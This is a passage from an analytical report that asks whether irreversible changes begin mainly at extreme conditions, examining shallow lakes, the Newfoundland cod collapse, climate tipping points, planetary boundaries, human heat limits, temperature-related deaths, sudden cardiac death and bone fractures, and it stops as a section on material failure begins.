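The experiments in Hillebrand's synthesis rarely lasted longer than a few tens of generations. Pollen, charcoal and algal remains in lake mud cover much longer periods. Seddon (2021), in *Special feature*, summarises nine studies of such records and finds several cases in which an ecosystem moved from one state to another.

Some ecosystem shifts began with an extreme event. In western North America, severe fires about 1,500 years ago turned a mixed forest into one of pure aspen. Fires have been rarer in the past 500 years, and the forest now seems to be drifting back, so the change, though long-lasting, may not be permanent. In the southern Congo, by contrast, a closed forest took at least 500 years to become open savanna while fires grew more frequent. No single year of such a slow shift need have been unusual, and a ten-year experiment would have missed it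 because the forest would still have looked healthy despite some fires.

Extreme events also often fail to cause lasting change. In Alaska, the nitrogen chemistry of one lake's surroundings returned to its earlier state within 50 years of each fire. (A change that took the full 50 years to fade would still count as irreversible here.)

One of the nine studies found that the mix of moss species in peat bogs changed abruptly when the water table crossed a certain depth, but the range of traits among the mosses, and with it how the bog functioned, stayed about the same. Hillebrand's synthesis covers ecosystem functions but not species composition. His team thinks thresholds are unlikely to be more common in composition, but the bogs and the New Forest both suggest otherwise. The most permanent losses are in composition, because a species can disappear while others take over its functions.

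### Are shallow lakes either clear or turbid?

Shallow lakes are the example ecologists cite most often of an ecosystem with two stable states. In a clear lake, light reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants hold down the mud, release substances that inhibit algae, and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. This keeps the water clear, which lets in more light for the plants. In a turbid lake, algae shade the bottom and the plants die. Wind and fish then stir up the bare mud, and the animals that eat algae lose their shelter.

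Algae can't dominate a lake with few nutrients, but they nearly always dominate one with very many. Between these extremes, at roughly 50 to 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, the theory predicts that a lake will be either clear or turbid, never halfway. In the fold model, both states are stable in this range. If the range exists, a storm that tears out the plants could turn a lake turbid for good in a year when its phosphorus level was not unusual.

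Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for the band in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. The average phosphorus concentration in their data lies inside it, so for these lakes the dangerous values would be ordinary ones. (Measured against the centuries before artificial fertiliser, many of the same values would probably be extreme.)

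Davidson and colleagues' test relies on averaging data over several years. Weather and fish numbers obscure the relation between nutrients and algae in any single summer, so scattered single-year data fit either theory. Averaging removes much of that scatter. If lakes have two states, the averages should form two groups, and a single line relating algae to nutrients should fit them no better than it fits single-year data. If lakes don't have two states, the line should fit the averages better. Davidson and colleagues checked on simulated lakes that the method could distinguish the two cases, then applied it to real lakes. Among lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in the averages, and the lakes did not separate into two groups.

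The main weakness is the small sample. Only 99 of the 902 lakes had enough consecutive data for a five-year average. When the researchers kept only lakes with intermediate nutrient levels, where the theory predicts two states, 27 remained, and the result was broadly similar but less clear. Another weakness is that they measured algae, while the theory is as much about plants.

Other evidence supports them, though. Managers have often cleared turbid lakes by removing the fish that eat the algae-eating animals. If the clear state were stable, the lakes should have stayed clear. Davidson and colleagues report that where managers did not also reduce nutrients, the water typically became turbid again over 5 to 10 years. Davidson and Sayer studied sediment from three shallow lakes and found decades of gradual biological change before the plants disappeared, with no clear sign of a sudden shift.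 When nutrients do fall, fish and plants can take 10 to 15 years to respond. A manager who waited only five years could mistake this lag for hysteresis and wrongly conclude that the damage was irreversible.

Later evidence is mixed. Graeber, McCarthy and colleagues, including Davidson, analysed 159 temperate lakes in *Consistent stoichiometric long-term relationships between nutrients and chlorophyll-a across shallow lakes* (2024). Nitrogen and phosphorus together typically explained 87% of the variation in five-year average algae levels, but only 12% of the year-to-year variation around those averages. The team did not test for two states, but the close fit to the five-year averages leaves little variation for two states to explain.

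Researchers at the Leibniz Institute of Freshwater Ecology in Germany defend the older theory. Langenhaun (2024), in *Dispelling doubts about an influential theory*, published data for a manuscript with the claim "alternative equilibria are common in shallow lakes" in its title. Langenhaun (2025), in *Global lake morphometries and nutrient loads suggest widespread occurrence of alternative equilibria*, released results from a computer model of lakes of many depths and sizes. The model runs each lake for 30 years from a clear start and again from a turbid start, under the same phosphorus load. Any lake whose final state depends on its starting state has two equilibria. This is close to the right test of irreversibility, and nobody could run it on thousands of real lakes. However, the results depend on how strong the modellers made the feedbacks, and the dispute is about how strong those feedbacks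 are in real lakes.

Individual lakes provide better evidence for two states than surveys do. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes sediment from a lake that flickered between clear and turbid conditions for years before it turned turbid for good. That is hard to explain if there is only one state for each nutrient level, unless the nutrients flickered too. Gilarranz (2022) examined satellite data on 1,015 lakes and found that 12.8% had shifts in productivity that looked compatible with a tipping point. This is at best a rough estimate of how common such lakes are, because the data cover only larger lakes and a compatible pattern isn't proof. It suggests that abrupt shifts happen, but not in most lakes.

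Even in lakes that do shift, something other than nutrients may be the main driver. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* links a shift in Lake Sanabria in Spain to low rainfall, which slowed the replacement of the lake's water and let the lake recycle more of its own nutrients. In the lake model in *Epiphyton phenology determines the persistence of submerged macrophytes*, the phosphorus threshold for a shift changes with the growth of algae on the leaves of underwater plants. A phosphorus level that was safe last year may therefore not be safe this year, so a long record of safe years at that level is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems.

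### Newfoundland cod

In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, which had operated for almost 500 years. Apart from small inshore fisheries, it stayed closed until 2024, when the government allowed a catch of 18,000 tonnes. The stock took more than three decades to recover even partly, even though fishing pressure had dropped far below its old level, so the collapse meets this report's definition of irreversible.

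Measured in tonnes, the fishing was not extreme when the collapse began. Catches were usually below 300,000 tonnes a year until the 1950s, then foreign factory trawlers pushed them to a peak of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. During the 1980s, after Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds, annual catches were between about 170,000 and 270,000 tonnes, well within the range of earlier decades.

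But the cod were far fewer by then, so a similar catch removed a much larger share of them. Managers intended the fleet to take a little under a fifth of the fishable stock each year, but they overestimated the stock, partly because trawlers kept finding the dense schools that remained. Later assessments concluded that the fleet had been taking about twice the intended share or more. As a share of the stock, the fishing pressure was extreme by the standards of the fishery's long history.

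A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a stock can grow to 4 million tonnes and adds 0.3 × *N* × (1 − *N*/4) million tonnes a year, where *N* is its size in millions of tonnes. If the fleet takes 250,000 tonnes every year, a stock of 3 million settles at about 2.8 million. But if a burst of heavy fishing has cut the stock to 1 million, it adds only 225,000 tonnes in the first year, so the same catch shrinks it by 25,000 tonnes. It shrinks by more each year after that, and no fish are left after about 12 years.

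In the model, the stock survived the extreme pressure but then collapsed under an ordinary catch. The real history is more complicated, because the stock partly recovered around 1980 and researchers still disagree about how much the unusually cold water of the early 1990s contributed to the collapse. Even so, a rule that kept landings close to their long-run average would have allowed most of the catches of the 1980s.

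## How far from past conditions do climate tipping points lie?

It is clearer which variable to watch for the climate than it was for the cod fishery, where landings were the wrong one. Researchers describe most climate tipping points in terms of global warming, the rise in average surface temperature since the 19th century. They also have a much longer record of temperature than of most lakes or fisheries, covering the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age. Temperatures were fairly stable in that period, and people took up farming and built cities. If climate tipping points lie outside the Holocene's temperature range, they are probably the strongest evidence that irreversible changes begin at extremes.

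Here, a change counts as irreversible if, unless people restore the system, it lasts at least a century after the global temperature returns to its old value. A temperature counts as extreme if it is within the warmest 5% of the Holocene.

### Five thresholds

*Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) combined evidence from past climates, observations and models to estimate the warming at which change in each of 16 systems would become self-sustaining. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) revised some of the estimates for the Global Tipping Points Report.

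| System | 2022: best estimate (range) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | 1.2°C (1–1.5) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 0.8–3.4°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 1–3°C, but 0.5°C as a precautionary limit |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | lower end cut to 1.5°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | uncertain |

Each system has its own feedback. As Greenland's ice melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where warmer air melts it faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland, so the edge retreats into thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. The Amazon's trees recycle its rain, so losing some of them dries out the rest of the forest. The Atlantic circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools and sinks, but meltwater makes the surface water lighter and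 less likely to sink. Overheated corals expel the algae that feed them, and if the corals die, seaweed can take over the reef.

Several of these changes would easily meet the definition of irreversible. In one climate model described in the 2025 chapter, once Greenland has lost enough ice to raise sea level by 0.4 metres, full regrowth takes tens of thousands of years and requires greenhouse gas concentrations below pre-industrial levels. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) says that an Amazon turned to savanna would have no viable way to return to forest for centuries, even if temperatures fell to current levels.

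### Compared with the Holocene

In *Holocene global mean surface temperature, a multi-method reconstruction approach*, Kaufman, McKay and colleagues (2020) estimated past temperatures from 1,319 records, such as pollen and the chemistry of sea-floor mud. In their median estimate, the warmest 200 years came about 6,500 years ago and were 0.7°C warmer than the 19th century. The warmest 1,000 years were 0.6°C warmer on average. The warmest five per cent of the Holocene covers just under 600 years, so extreme temperatures begin at roughly 0.6°C above the 19th-century level.

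By that measure, every range in the table lies entirely among extreme temperatures, except for the precautionary limit for West Antarctica. The ice sheet there survived several centuries at about 0.6°C, so its threshold is higher than 0.5°C, the warm period was too short to destroy it, or the sea around Antarctica warmed less than the world as a whole.

The Holocene's peak is uncertain too. The 90% range for the warmest 200 years is 0.3 to 1.8°C, and at 1.8°C the 2022 best estimates for corals and both ice sheets would fall inside the Holocene's range. But the high values come mainly from one of Kaufman's five statistical methods, which gives 1.1°C for the period around 6,000 years ago. The other four give 0.4 to 0.5°C, and earlier reconstructions also suggest that the 1.1°C estimate is too high. Samantha Bova, who led a rival reconstruction, argues in *Scientists solve a major climate mystery*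 that the apparent cooling since then reflects seasonal temperatures and that the yearly average rose throughout the Holocene. If she is right, there was no warm peak 6,500 years ago, and the thresholds are even further from past conditions.

### How strong is this case?

The temperature ranges are expert judgements. Armstrong McKay told Tandon (2022), in *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points*, that the 2022 work was "inevitably subjective". Sebastian Bathiany, a climate scientist who was not involved, thinks the uncertainties are still too large for quantitative statements. For example, when researchers ran twelve models of the Amazon to the year 2300, nine showed some dieback, at anywhere from 1.5 to 10.2°C of warming.

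Only the lower ends of the estimated threshold ranges matter for the question of clustering. An Amazon threshold of 4°C would be far outside the Holocene range, as would one of 10°C. Some evidence for the lower ends doesn't depend on climate models. Reefs, ice sheets and the Amazon all survived the Holocene's warmest centuries, and a system that responds within decades would probably have tipped then if its threshold were much lower than estimated. This argument is weaker for ice sheets, which can take thousands of years to collapse.

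A bigger problem is that researchers looked for parts of the Earth that warming could tip, so it is unsurprising that the changes they found need a lot of warming. Their list therefore can't show what share of irreversible changes begin at extreme temperatures. One possible counterexample is the subpolar gyre, a system of currents south of Greenland. Clam shells and similar records suggest that it passed a tipping point in the 14th century, when the global temperature was ordinary for the Holocene. The likely causes were meltwater from glaciers and an unusual flow of Arctic sea ice. It is unclear whether the change was irreversible in the sense used here.

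Drivers other than warming can also lower a temperature threshold. In a modelling study that the 2025 chapter cites, the Amazon died back regionally at 3.7 to 4.0°C of warming without deforestation, but at 1.5 to 1.9°C once people had cleared 22 to 28% of the forest. The Atlantic circulation may also be sensitive to random variation and to the speed of warming. In two climate models, random variation in sea ice triggered abrupt weakening without added fresh water or an extreme emissions scenario. Another study found such chance collapses unlikely unless the circulation is already close to its threshold. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, warn that rapid warming could shut the circulation down before the temperature reaches any critical level.

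The thaw of permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, causes irreversible change without a global threshold. Thaw can suddenly accelerate at particular sites, but over the whole Arctic it grows roughly in proportion to warming. Much of the carbon it releases can't be restored to the soil on any human timescale, because frozen soils take so long to form. Even the first half-degree of warming therefore causes some permanent loss, which grows with further warming.

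Climate thresholds are good evidence that large, self-sustaining changes become more likely outside the range of Holocene conditions, but much weaker evidence that most irreversible changes begin there.

### Passing a threshold and coming back

In a temperature overshoot, warming exceeds a limit and then falls back below it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wrote in The Financial Express' *UN chief’s message* (2026) that the world is heading for a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C. Whether that tips a system depends on the overshoot's duration as well as its size, because a system that responds slowly may change little before the temperature falls.

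The fold model makes this precise. In that model the lower stable state disappears when the driver μ exceeds 0.385. Suppose μ rises smoothly past that value and falls back along a parabola. Near the fold, the system recovers if

> (peak excess over 0.385) × (time spent above 0.385)² < about 2.3

If μ peaks 2.5% above the edge, it can stay above for about 15 time units without tipping the system, compared with about 8 if it peaks 10% above. An overshoot four times as high must therefore be about half as long, a relationship that Paul Ritchie and colleagues described in 2021. Fifteen units would be 15 years for a system whose time unit is one year, and 1,500 years for a system that responds a hundred times more slowly.

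Greenland's ice sheet responds slowly, so temporarily exceeding its warming threshold may not tip it. In 2023, Nils Bochow and colleagues tested such overshoots in two ice-sheet models and found a threshold between 1.7 and 2.3°C. Even after a peak of 6°C or more, bringing warming below 1.5°C within a few centuries prevented much of the ice loss in the models. Sea level could still rise by several metres in the meantime, even if the ice sheet didn't tip.

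Greenland's ice sheet partly collapsed in a warm period that began about 130,000 years ago, when the world was up to about 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. It seems to have lost more ice in another warm period about 400,000 years ago. That earlier period may have been warmer, at up to about 2°C above pre-industrial levels, but the 2025 chapter attributes the larger loss to the warmth lasting longer.

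Reefs have far less time, because a marine heatwave can kill corals within months. Between 2023 and 2025, more than 80% of the world's warm-water reefs experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) argue in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* that keeping working reefs at any meaningful scale requires bringing warming back below 1.2°C with as little overshoot as possible. A penalty based on distance from past conditions, but not on duration, would treat a day at 2°C the same as a century at 2°C.

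### Planetary boundaries

Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 2009. Their planetary boundaries framework takes the Holocene as its baseline because it is the only state of the Earth known to have supported large, settled societies. For each of nine processes, researchers choose something to measure, estimate the range in which serious risk might begin, and set the boundary at the cautious end. The 2025 *Planetary Health Check*, led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that people had crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

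| Process | Example of a boundary | Crossed by 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide | Yes |
| Ocean acidification | 80% of the pre-industrial level of a mineral measure that shell-builders depend on | Yes |
| Ozone depletion | 5% less ozone than before industry | No |
| Loss of living nature | 10 extinctions per million species per year | Yes |
| Land use | 75% of original forest still standing | Yes |
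| Fresh water | Unusually wet or dry conditions over more land than in nearly all pre-industrial years | Yes |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | 62 million tonnes of nitrogen a year deliberately taken from the air | Yes |
| Synthetic substances | No release without adequate safety testing | Yes |
| Airborne particles | A limit on the difference in haze between the hemispheres | No |

The freshwater boundary is based almost entirely on distance from past conditions, and its calculation doesn't require rivers to have a tipping point. For each place, researchers take the range of pre-industrial river flow and soil moisture, leaving out the driest 5% and wettest 5% of conditions. They then measure how much of the world's land is outside its local range. The boundary is the 95th percentile of that area in pre-industrial times, which is about 10% of land for river flow. In the 2023 assessment, 18% of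 land was outside its range for river flow.

The 2009 paper linked only three of the nine processes to known global thresholds: climate change, ocean acidification and ozone depletion. In 2012, Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group in California, centred their criticism on this point, arguing that six of the boundaries, including those for land use, nitrogen and biodiversity, had no global threshold behind them. More nitrogen fertiliser, for instance, can poison a lake in one country and prevent hunger in another, so a world total is a poor guide to either effect. In 2018, the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm went further and called the biodiversity boundary implausible science. They worried that such a boundary could make all the damage short of it look acceptable.

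Rockström and colleagues replied that a boundary marks where the risk of leaving Holocene-like conditions starts to rise, which is different from a tipping point, and that the framework never assumed every process had a tipping point. They argued that people should stop well before any threshold because they may only discover where it was by crossing it. Lade and colleagues defended limits for ecosystems in much the same way.

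This is a reasonable defence of caution, and it answers the objection that a boundary without a threshold is meaningless. But it also means the boundaries aren't evidence that irreversible changes cluster at extremes. For the six without known global thresholds, the framework largely assumes that distance from the Holocene is dangerous, so crossing them shows that conditions are unusual, not that anything irreversible has begun. Even a global threshold need not mean permanent damage, since the ozone layer is slowly recovering after countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying it.

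### Which present?

The distance to a tipping point depends on the baseline, because the present climate is already unusually warm and still warming. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than in preindustrial times, roughly twice the estimated peak warming earlier in the Holocene. newmobility.news' *One more warning* (2026) describes an analysis by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf, who found that the world warmed by about 0.2°C per decade between 1970 and 2015 and by about 0.35°C per decade since. The recent rate puts the world on track to reach 1.5°C before 2030, according to AGU's *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026).

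Keeping emissions at today's level would keep raising the temperature, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* reports that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to a record 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. If warming continued at its recent pace for 20 years, it would reach about 2.1°C, even with little change in emissions from year to year. To hold the temperature at today's level, people would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero, which would require an enormous change in how they produce energy and food.

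Even stopping warming now might not be enough to avoid tipping points. Today's temperature is already above the best estimate of the threshold for coral reefs, 1.2°C of warming. In some models, but not all, part of West Antarctica's ice eventually collapses without further warming. To get back below 1.2°C, people would have to cool the planet by about 0.2°C, which would move it away from its present state and closer to Holocene conditions.

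## Do bodies fail at physiological extremes or within the ordinary range?

Researchers know the limits of the human body better than those of an ice sheet, because they can put volunteers in a hot room and measure how their bodies respond. Death registers and hospital records also cover millions of people, so researchers can calculate both how dangerous extreme values are and what share of deaths occur at them.

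Here, a change counts as irreversible if it lasts for the rest of a person's life, regardless of spending on treatment. Death always qualifies, but a broken bone does so only if it leaves lasting disability, so fractures are weaker evidence. An extreme day is among the coldest 2.5% or hottest 2.5% of days in a given place. For hearts and bones, doctors use their own thresholds, which may not match the most extreme 5% of values.

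### Narrow bands

The best argument that bodies fail at extremes is that they hold their internal conditions nearly constant. Core temperature, the temperature of the internal organs, stays within about half a degree of 36.8°C whatever the weather, according to *Heat, humidity and health impacts*. The pH of arterial blood normally stays between 7.35 and 7.45, and the lungs keep that blood nearly saturated with oxygen. Without oxygen, the brain begins to suffer permanent damage within minutes.

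Dangerous core temperatures are not far outside the normal range. In *No evidence of higher peak heat tolerance in the afternoon*, volunteers doing light work in severe heat gave up after about two hours on average, at a core temperature of about 39.1 or 39.2°C. *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events* defines heat stroke as beginning above 40°C. *Heat Stress and Kidney Injury* reports that the risk of multiple organ failure increases rapidly above 40.5°C, though the body tolerates cooling somewhat better.

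But core temperature is part of the body's state, and it reaches 40.5°C only after regulation has already failed. The driver is the weather.

### How much heat people can endure

In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed a limit for the human body of six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* describes this limit as still one of the most cited. The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool the air to, so it reflects both heat and humidity.

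Later experiments found a lower limit. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University report in Scientific American that the core temperature of healthy young adults starts to rise continuously at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C, reached, for example, when the air is 38°C at 60% humidity.

Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, tested whether such short experiments predict what happens over a whole day. They first exposed 12 volunteers to rising humidity to find the point at which each one's core temperature began to climb. The volunteers later returned to spend nine hours just above their estimated limits, at 42°C and 57% humidity. Their core temperatures kept rising and many couldn't finish, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. Those conditions amount to a wet-bulb temperature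 of about 34°C (by the formula in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*), which the old limit would have classed as survivable. Meade and his colleagues projected that heat stroke would set in after about 10 hours on average, Harvard Magazine's *Why Heat Waves Make You Miserable* (2025) reports.

These experiments measure when the body can no longer shed as much heat as it gains. *How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) distinguishes this from the point at which people become uncomfortable and the point at which they can no longer function or survive. How long someone can survive after losing heat balance depends on how fast their temperature rises. Repeated exposure also matters. Bloomberg's *Man Shuts Himself in 104F Chamber in Quest to Study Heat Stress* (2025) describes how Glen Kenny, a 61-year-old physiologist, spent three days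 in a chamber with a daytime temperature of 40°C. He felt fine on the first day, but on the second his core temperature briefly reached nearly 40°C.

The limit also varies with age and humidity. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates wet-bulb limits of 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones. The old limit of 35°C is most misleading in hot, dry air. Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) describes a study that applied a similar model to six deadly heatwaves, including those in Seville in 2003 and Mecca in 2024. None came close to a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, but all six included periods that older people could not have survived in the sun. In Phoenix and Larkana, they could not have survived some of these periods even in the shade.

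That is good evidence that extreme heat can kill by itself. But we can learn little from it about the share of deaths that extreme heat causes, because the researchers picked heatwaves that had killed thousands of people.

Even in a heatwave, most victims don't die of overheating. *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events* reports that of about 15,000 excess deaths in France in 2003, heat stroke or hyperthermia caused 1,670 and dehydration 1,754. Together these causes account for 23% of the deaths. Meade told Harvard Magazine that most heat-related deaths are cardiovascular, because the heart has to work harder when the body is hot. A weak heart can fail from the effort of keeping core temperature normal, so the person may die before core temperature gets near 40°C.

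### Deaths in ordinary weather

In *Mortality risk attributable to high and low ambient temperature* (2015), Gasparrini, Guo and colleagues analysed 74 million deaths in 384 places in 13 countries to find out how many people die from ordinary temperatures. For each place, they estimated how a day's average temperature affected the number of deaths over the following 21 days. They then compared each day's temperature with the one at which the fewest people died.

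"Mortality risk attributable to high and low ambient temperature" (Gasparrini et al., 2015) attributes 7.71% of all deaths to temperatures above or below the optimum, the temperature at which mortality is lowest. Extremely hot or cold days account for 0.86% of all deaths, or about 11% of the temperature-related deaths.

Extreme days were still deadlier on average than other days. The 0.86 spread over 5% of days comes to 0.172 for each 1% of days, while the remaining 6.85 spread over 95% comes to 0.072. An extreme day therefore had about 2.4 times as many temperature deaths as another day. Extreme days would account for half of these deaths only if the ratio were 19, so temperature deaths cluster at extremes only in the weak sense.

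Moderate cold caused most of the deaths attributed to temperature, and 6.66% of all deaths. The optimum temperature was warmer than about 81% of days in the typical location and 90% in the United Kingdom, so a pleasant April day can count as moderately cold. Most of the temperature-related deaths therefore came from ordinary weather, and eliminating extreme temperatures would prevent few of them.

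Kannankeril Joseph, Conte Keivabu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harvesting Effect and Extreme Temperature-Related Mortality in Italy* that cold narrows blood vessels and raises blood pressure, which can cause heart attacks and strokes. They also cite researchers who attribute Europe's excess winter deaths mainly to influenza and other infections rather than to the cold itself. Gasparrini and colleagues adjusted for season, but cold weather and infections often occur together, so some of the deaths they attribute to moderate cold may have been due to infection.

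Some people killed by heat or cold would have died soon anyway, an effect epidemiologists call harvesting. Gasparrini and colleagues tracked the effect of each day's temperature on deaths for three weeks, so that deaths brought forward by only a few days would cancel out. This doesn't remove deaths brought forward by several months. Kannankeril Joseph and colleagues studied Italians aged 60 and over and found signs that a deadly winter left fewer frail people to die on moderately warm days the next summer. Extremely hot days still killed many people after such winters. If moderate cold also mostly brings forward deaths that were already close, it accounts for a smaller share of lost years of life than of deaths. The Italian results don't establish whether moderate cold has this effect.

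### Heat is different from cold

The overall figure combines very different results for heat and cold. *Estimating the impacts of nonoptimal temperatures on mortality* (Shrestha, Sevcenco and colleagues, 2024) applied almost the same method to about 700,000 deaths in British Columbia, Canada, from 2001 to 2021. The table compares the British Columbia results with those for the 13 countries. Some of the 13-country figures are differences between published totals, and the shares of days assume the typical optimum.

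| Temperature | Share of days, 13 countries | Share of all deaths, 13 countries | Deaths per 100,000 people a year, British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 2.5% | 0.63% | 2.88 |
| Moderate cold | about 78.5% | 6.66% | 47.04 |
| Moderate heat | about 16.5% | 0.19% | 0.94 |
| Extreme heat | 2.5% | 0.23% | 3.10 |

In British Columbia, extreme days caused 6% of cold deaths but 77% of heat deaths. In the 13 countries, they caused 9% of cold deaths and 55% of heat deaths. Most heat deaths therefore came from extreme days and most cold deaths from less extreme ones, so a conclusion drawn from one can't be generalized to the other.

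Part of the reason is that risk rises slowly as the weather gets colder but steeply as it gets hotter. In the 13 countries, an extremely cold day was about 3 times as deadly as a moderately cold one, while an extremely hot day was about 8 times as deadly as a moderately hot one. The other part is how often such days occur. There are about 31 moderately cold days for each extremely cold one, but fewer than 7 moderately hot days for each extremely hot one, because the optimum temperature is quite warm. As a result, moderate cold kills far more people in total than extreme cold, while extreme heat kills more than moderate heat.

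The Canadian result for heat depends heavily on the heat dome of 2021, a spell of record temperatures. The researchers' model estimates 454 heat deaths between 25 June and 11 July that year, about 12% of its total for the 21 years. Coroners counted 594. Without 2021, the risk curve flattens at the hottest temperatures, so the same analysis a year earlier would have made extreme heat look less dangerous. The estimate for moderate heat is also uncertain, since its confidence interval includes zero.

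### Sudden death with a normal heartbeat on record

Doctors often judge how well a heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. At least 50% is normal, and 35% or less is severely reduced. Doctors have relied mainly on this measure to decide who should get an implanted defibrillator, a device that can shock the heart back into rhythm.

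Silvola, Holmström and colleagues (2025), in *Left ventricular ejection fraction and myocardial fibrosis in sudden cardiac death*, studied 5,869 people in northern Finland who had died suddenly of heart disease, as determined by autopsy. For 716 of them, an earlier heart scan had recorded ejection fraction, which was normal in 62.7%, mildly reduced in 21.9% and severely reduced in only 15.4%.

Doctors mostly scan hearts they are already worried about, so the people with scans were not typical of all the victims, more than half of whom had no diagnosed heart disease. Those with scans had heavier hearts, with an average weight of 548 grams compared with 473 for the rest, and 58% of them had visible scars on the heart muscle, compared with 39%. The share of all victims with severely reduced function was therefore probably below 15%. If none of the people without scans had it, the share would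 be 110 out of 5,869, or about 2%.

The 15% figure may also be too low, because the typical scan was two years old when the person died, and some hearts must have weakened in the meantime. An earlier study in Oregon found severely reduced function in 30% of cases, which is still a minority. Silvola and colleagues think better treatment of heart failure may explain the fall since then.

The Finnish data don't give the risk rate, because the researchers had no comparison group of living people. But a normal ejection fraction clearly doesn't guarantee safety. In *Predicting Sudden Cardiac Death in Heart Failure*, Feola, Landra and colleagues (2026) report that about 1.3% of heart failure patients with normal or mildly reduced ejection fractions die suddenly each year. In the Finnish district, which has about 600,000 inhabitants, the rate was about 0.05% a year. Heart failure patients are much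 older than the general population, which probably explains much of the gap.

The autopsies suggest that ejection fraction can miss fibrosis, scar-like tissue that can disturb the heart's electrical signals. About 95% of the scanned victims had some fibrosis, and nearly half of those with the most had a normal ejection fraction on record. It is hard to know how unusual their hearts were without autopsies of similar people who died of something else.

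### Bones above the threshold

Studies of bone density can give both the share of cases and the risk rate. Doctors express density as a T-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for healthy young adults, and diagnose osteoporosis at −2.5 or lower.

*Deterioration of Cortical and Trabecular Microstructure Identifies Women With Osteopenia* (Chapurlat, Bui and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,100 French women past menopause in two cohorts. Of these women, 114 (5.4%) had osteoporosis, so the medical threshold happens to be close to the 5% cut-off. Over four years, 22.8% of the women with osteoporosis broke a bone, compared with 7.9% of the others. Yet 157 of the 183 women who had fractures (86%) did not have osteoporosis. This share varied with the length of follow-up and the type of fracture but was generally around 80%.

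Most women in the larger cohort were chosen for their moderately low bone density, which could have inflated that share. But the pattern also appears in the other cohort, where 92 of the 106 women who had fractures over eight years did not have osteoporosis.

In the Chinese city of Changsha, Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship between bone mineral density and fragility fracture risk*, found nearly the reverse. Among 2,423 women with fractures, 78.9% had osteoporosis in the spine and 67.2% had it in the hip. (For men, the figures were 49.5% and 43.2%.)

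Some of the disagreement is about the cut-off. The researchers compared these patients with women of the same age who had no fractures, whose spinal T-scores averaged −1.48 with a standard deviation of 1.19. If those scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the women without fractures were also below the osteoporosis cut-off of −2.5, so that score was not extreme in this population. The lowest 5% would be below about −3.4. By the same kind of calculation, about 42% of the women with fractures were below −3.4, which is no longer a majority but is three times the French share.

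The studies also counted different fractures. Three-quarters of the women in Changsha had broken vertebrae, and their spinal density was much lower than that of women with fractures outside the spine and hip. The Changsha women were hospital patients, and doctors measured their density after the fracture, whereas the French researchers measured it beforehand. Li and colleagues cite a population study in which 64% of women with hip fractures had osteoporosis, compared with 44% of women with any non-vertebral fracture. Whether most fractures happen at extremely low density may depend on which bones researchers count.

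Density is also an incomplete measure of strength, because a modest loss of density can leave a bone unusually weak. Chapurlat and colleagues used detailed wrist scans to score how porous the dense outer layer of bone had become and how much of the spongy interior had thinned. They cite research in which the bending strength of the outer layer varies with the seventh power of the fraction that is solid, and that of the interior with the third power. If so, losing a tenth of the solid material would weaken the outer layer by 52% and the interior by 27%.

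The score identified many at-risk women whom the density threshold had missed. Among women aged 70 and over without osteoporosis, 54% of those who broke a bone within four years had a high score, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Across all ages, though, only 32% of the women without osteoporosis who broke a bone had a high score, so most of these fractures happened to women whose density and microstructure were both on the safe side of the thresholds. Two of the researchers own shares in StraxCorp, the company behind the scoring software, which is a reason to want an independent test.

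Density and microstructure describe the bone's state, but the force on the bone drives the fracture. Li and colleagues included only fractures that occurred without a fall or after a fall from standing height or less, and they excluded car accidents. Every fracture they counted therefore began under a load that healthy bones usually withstand.

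## Do materials break mainly when they are overloaded?

Steel can break when it is overloaded, but it can also break under a load it would normally withstand. Engineers can explain fairly exactly how each kind of break happens. They also decide how much load a structure will carry, and that decision affects which kinds of breaks still occur and can be counted.

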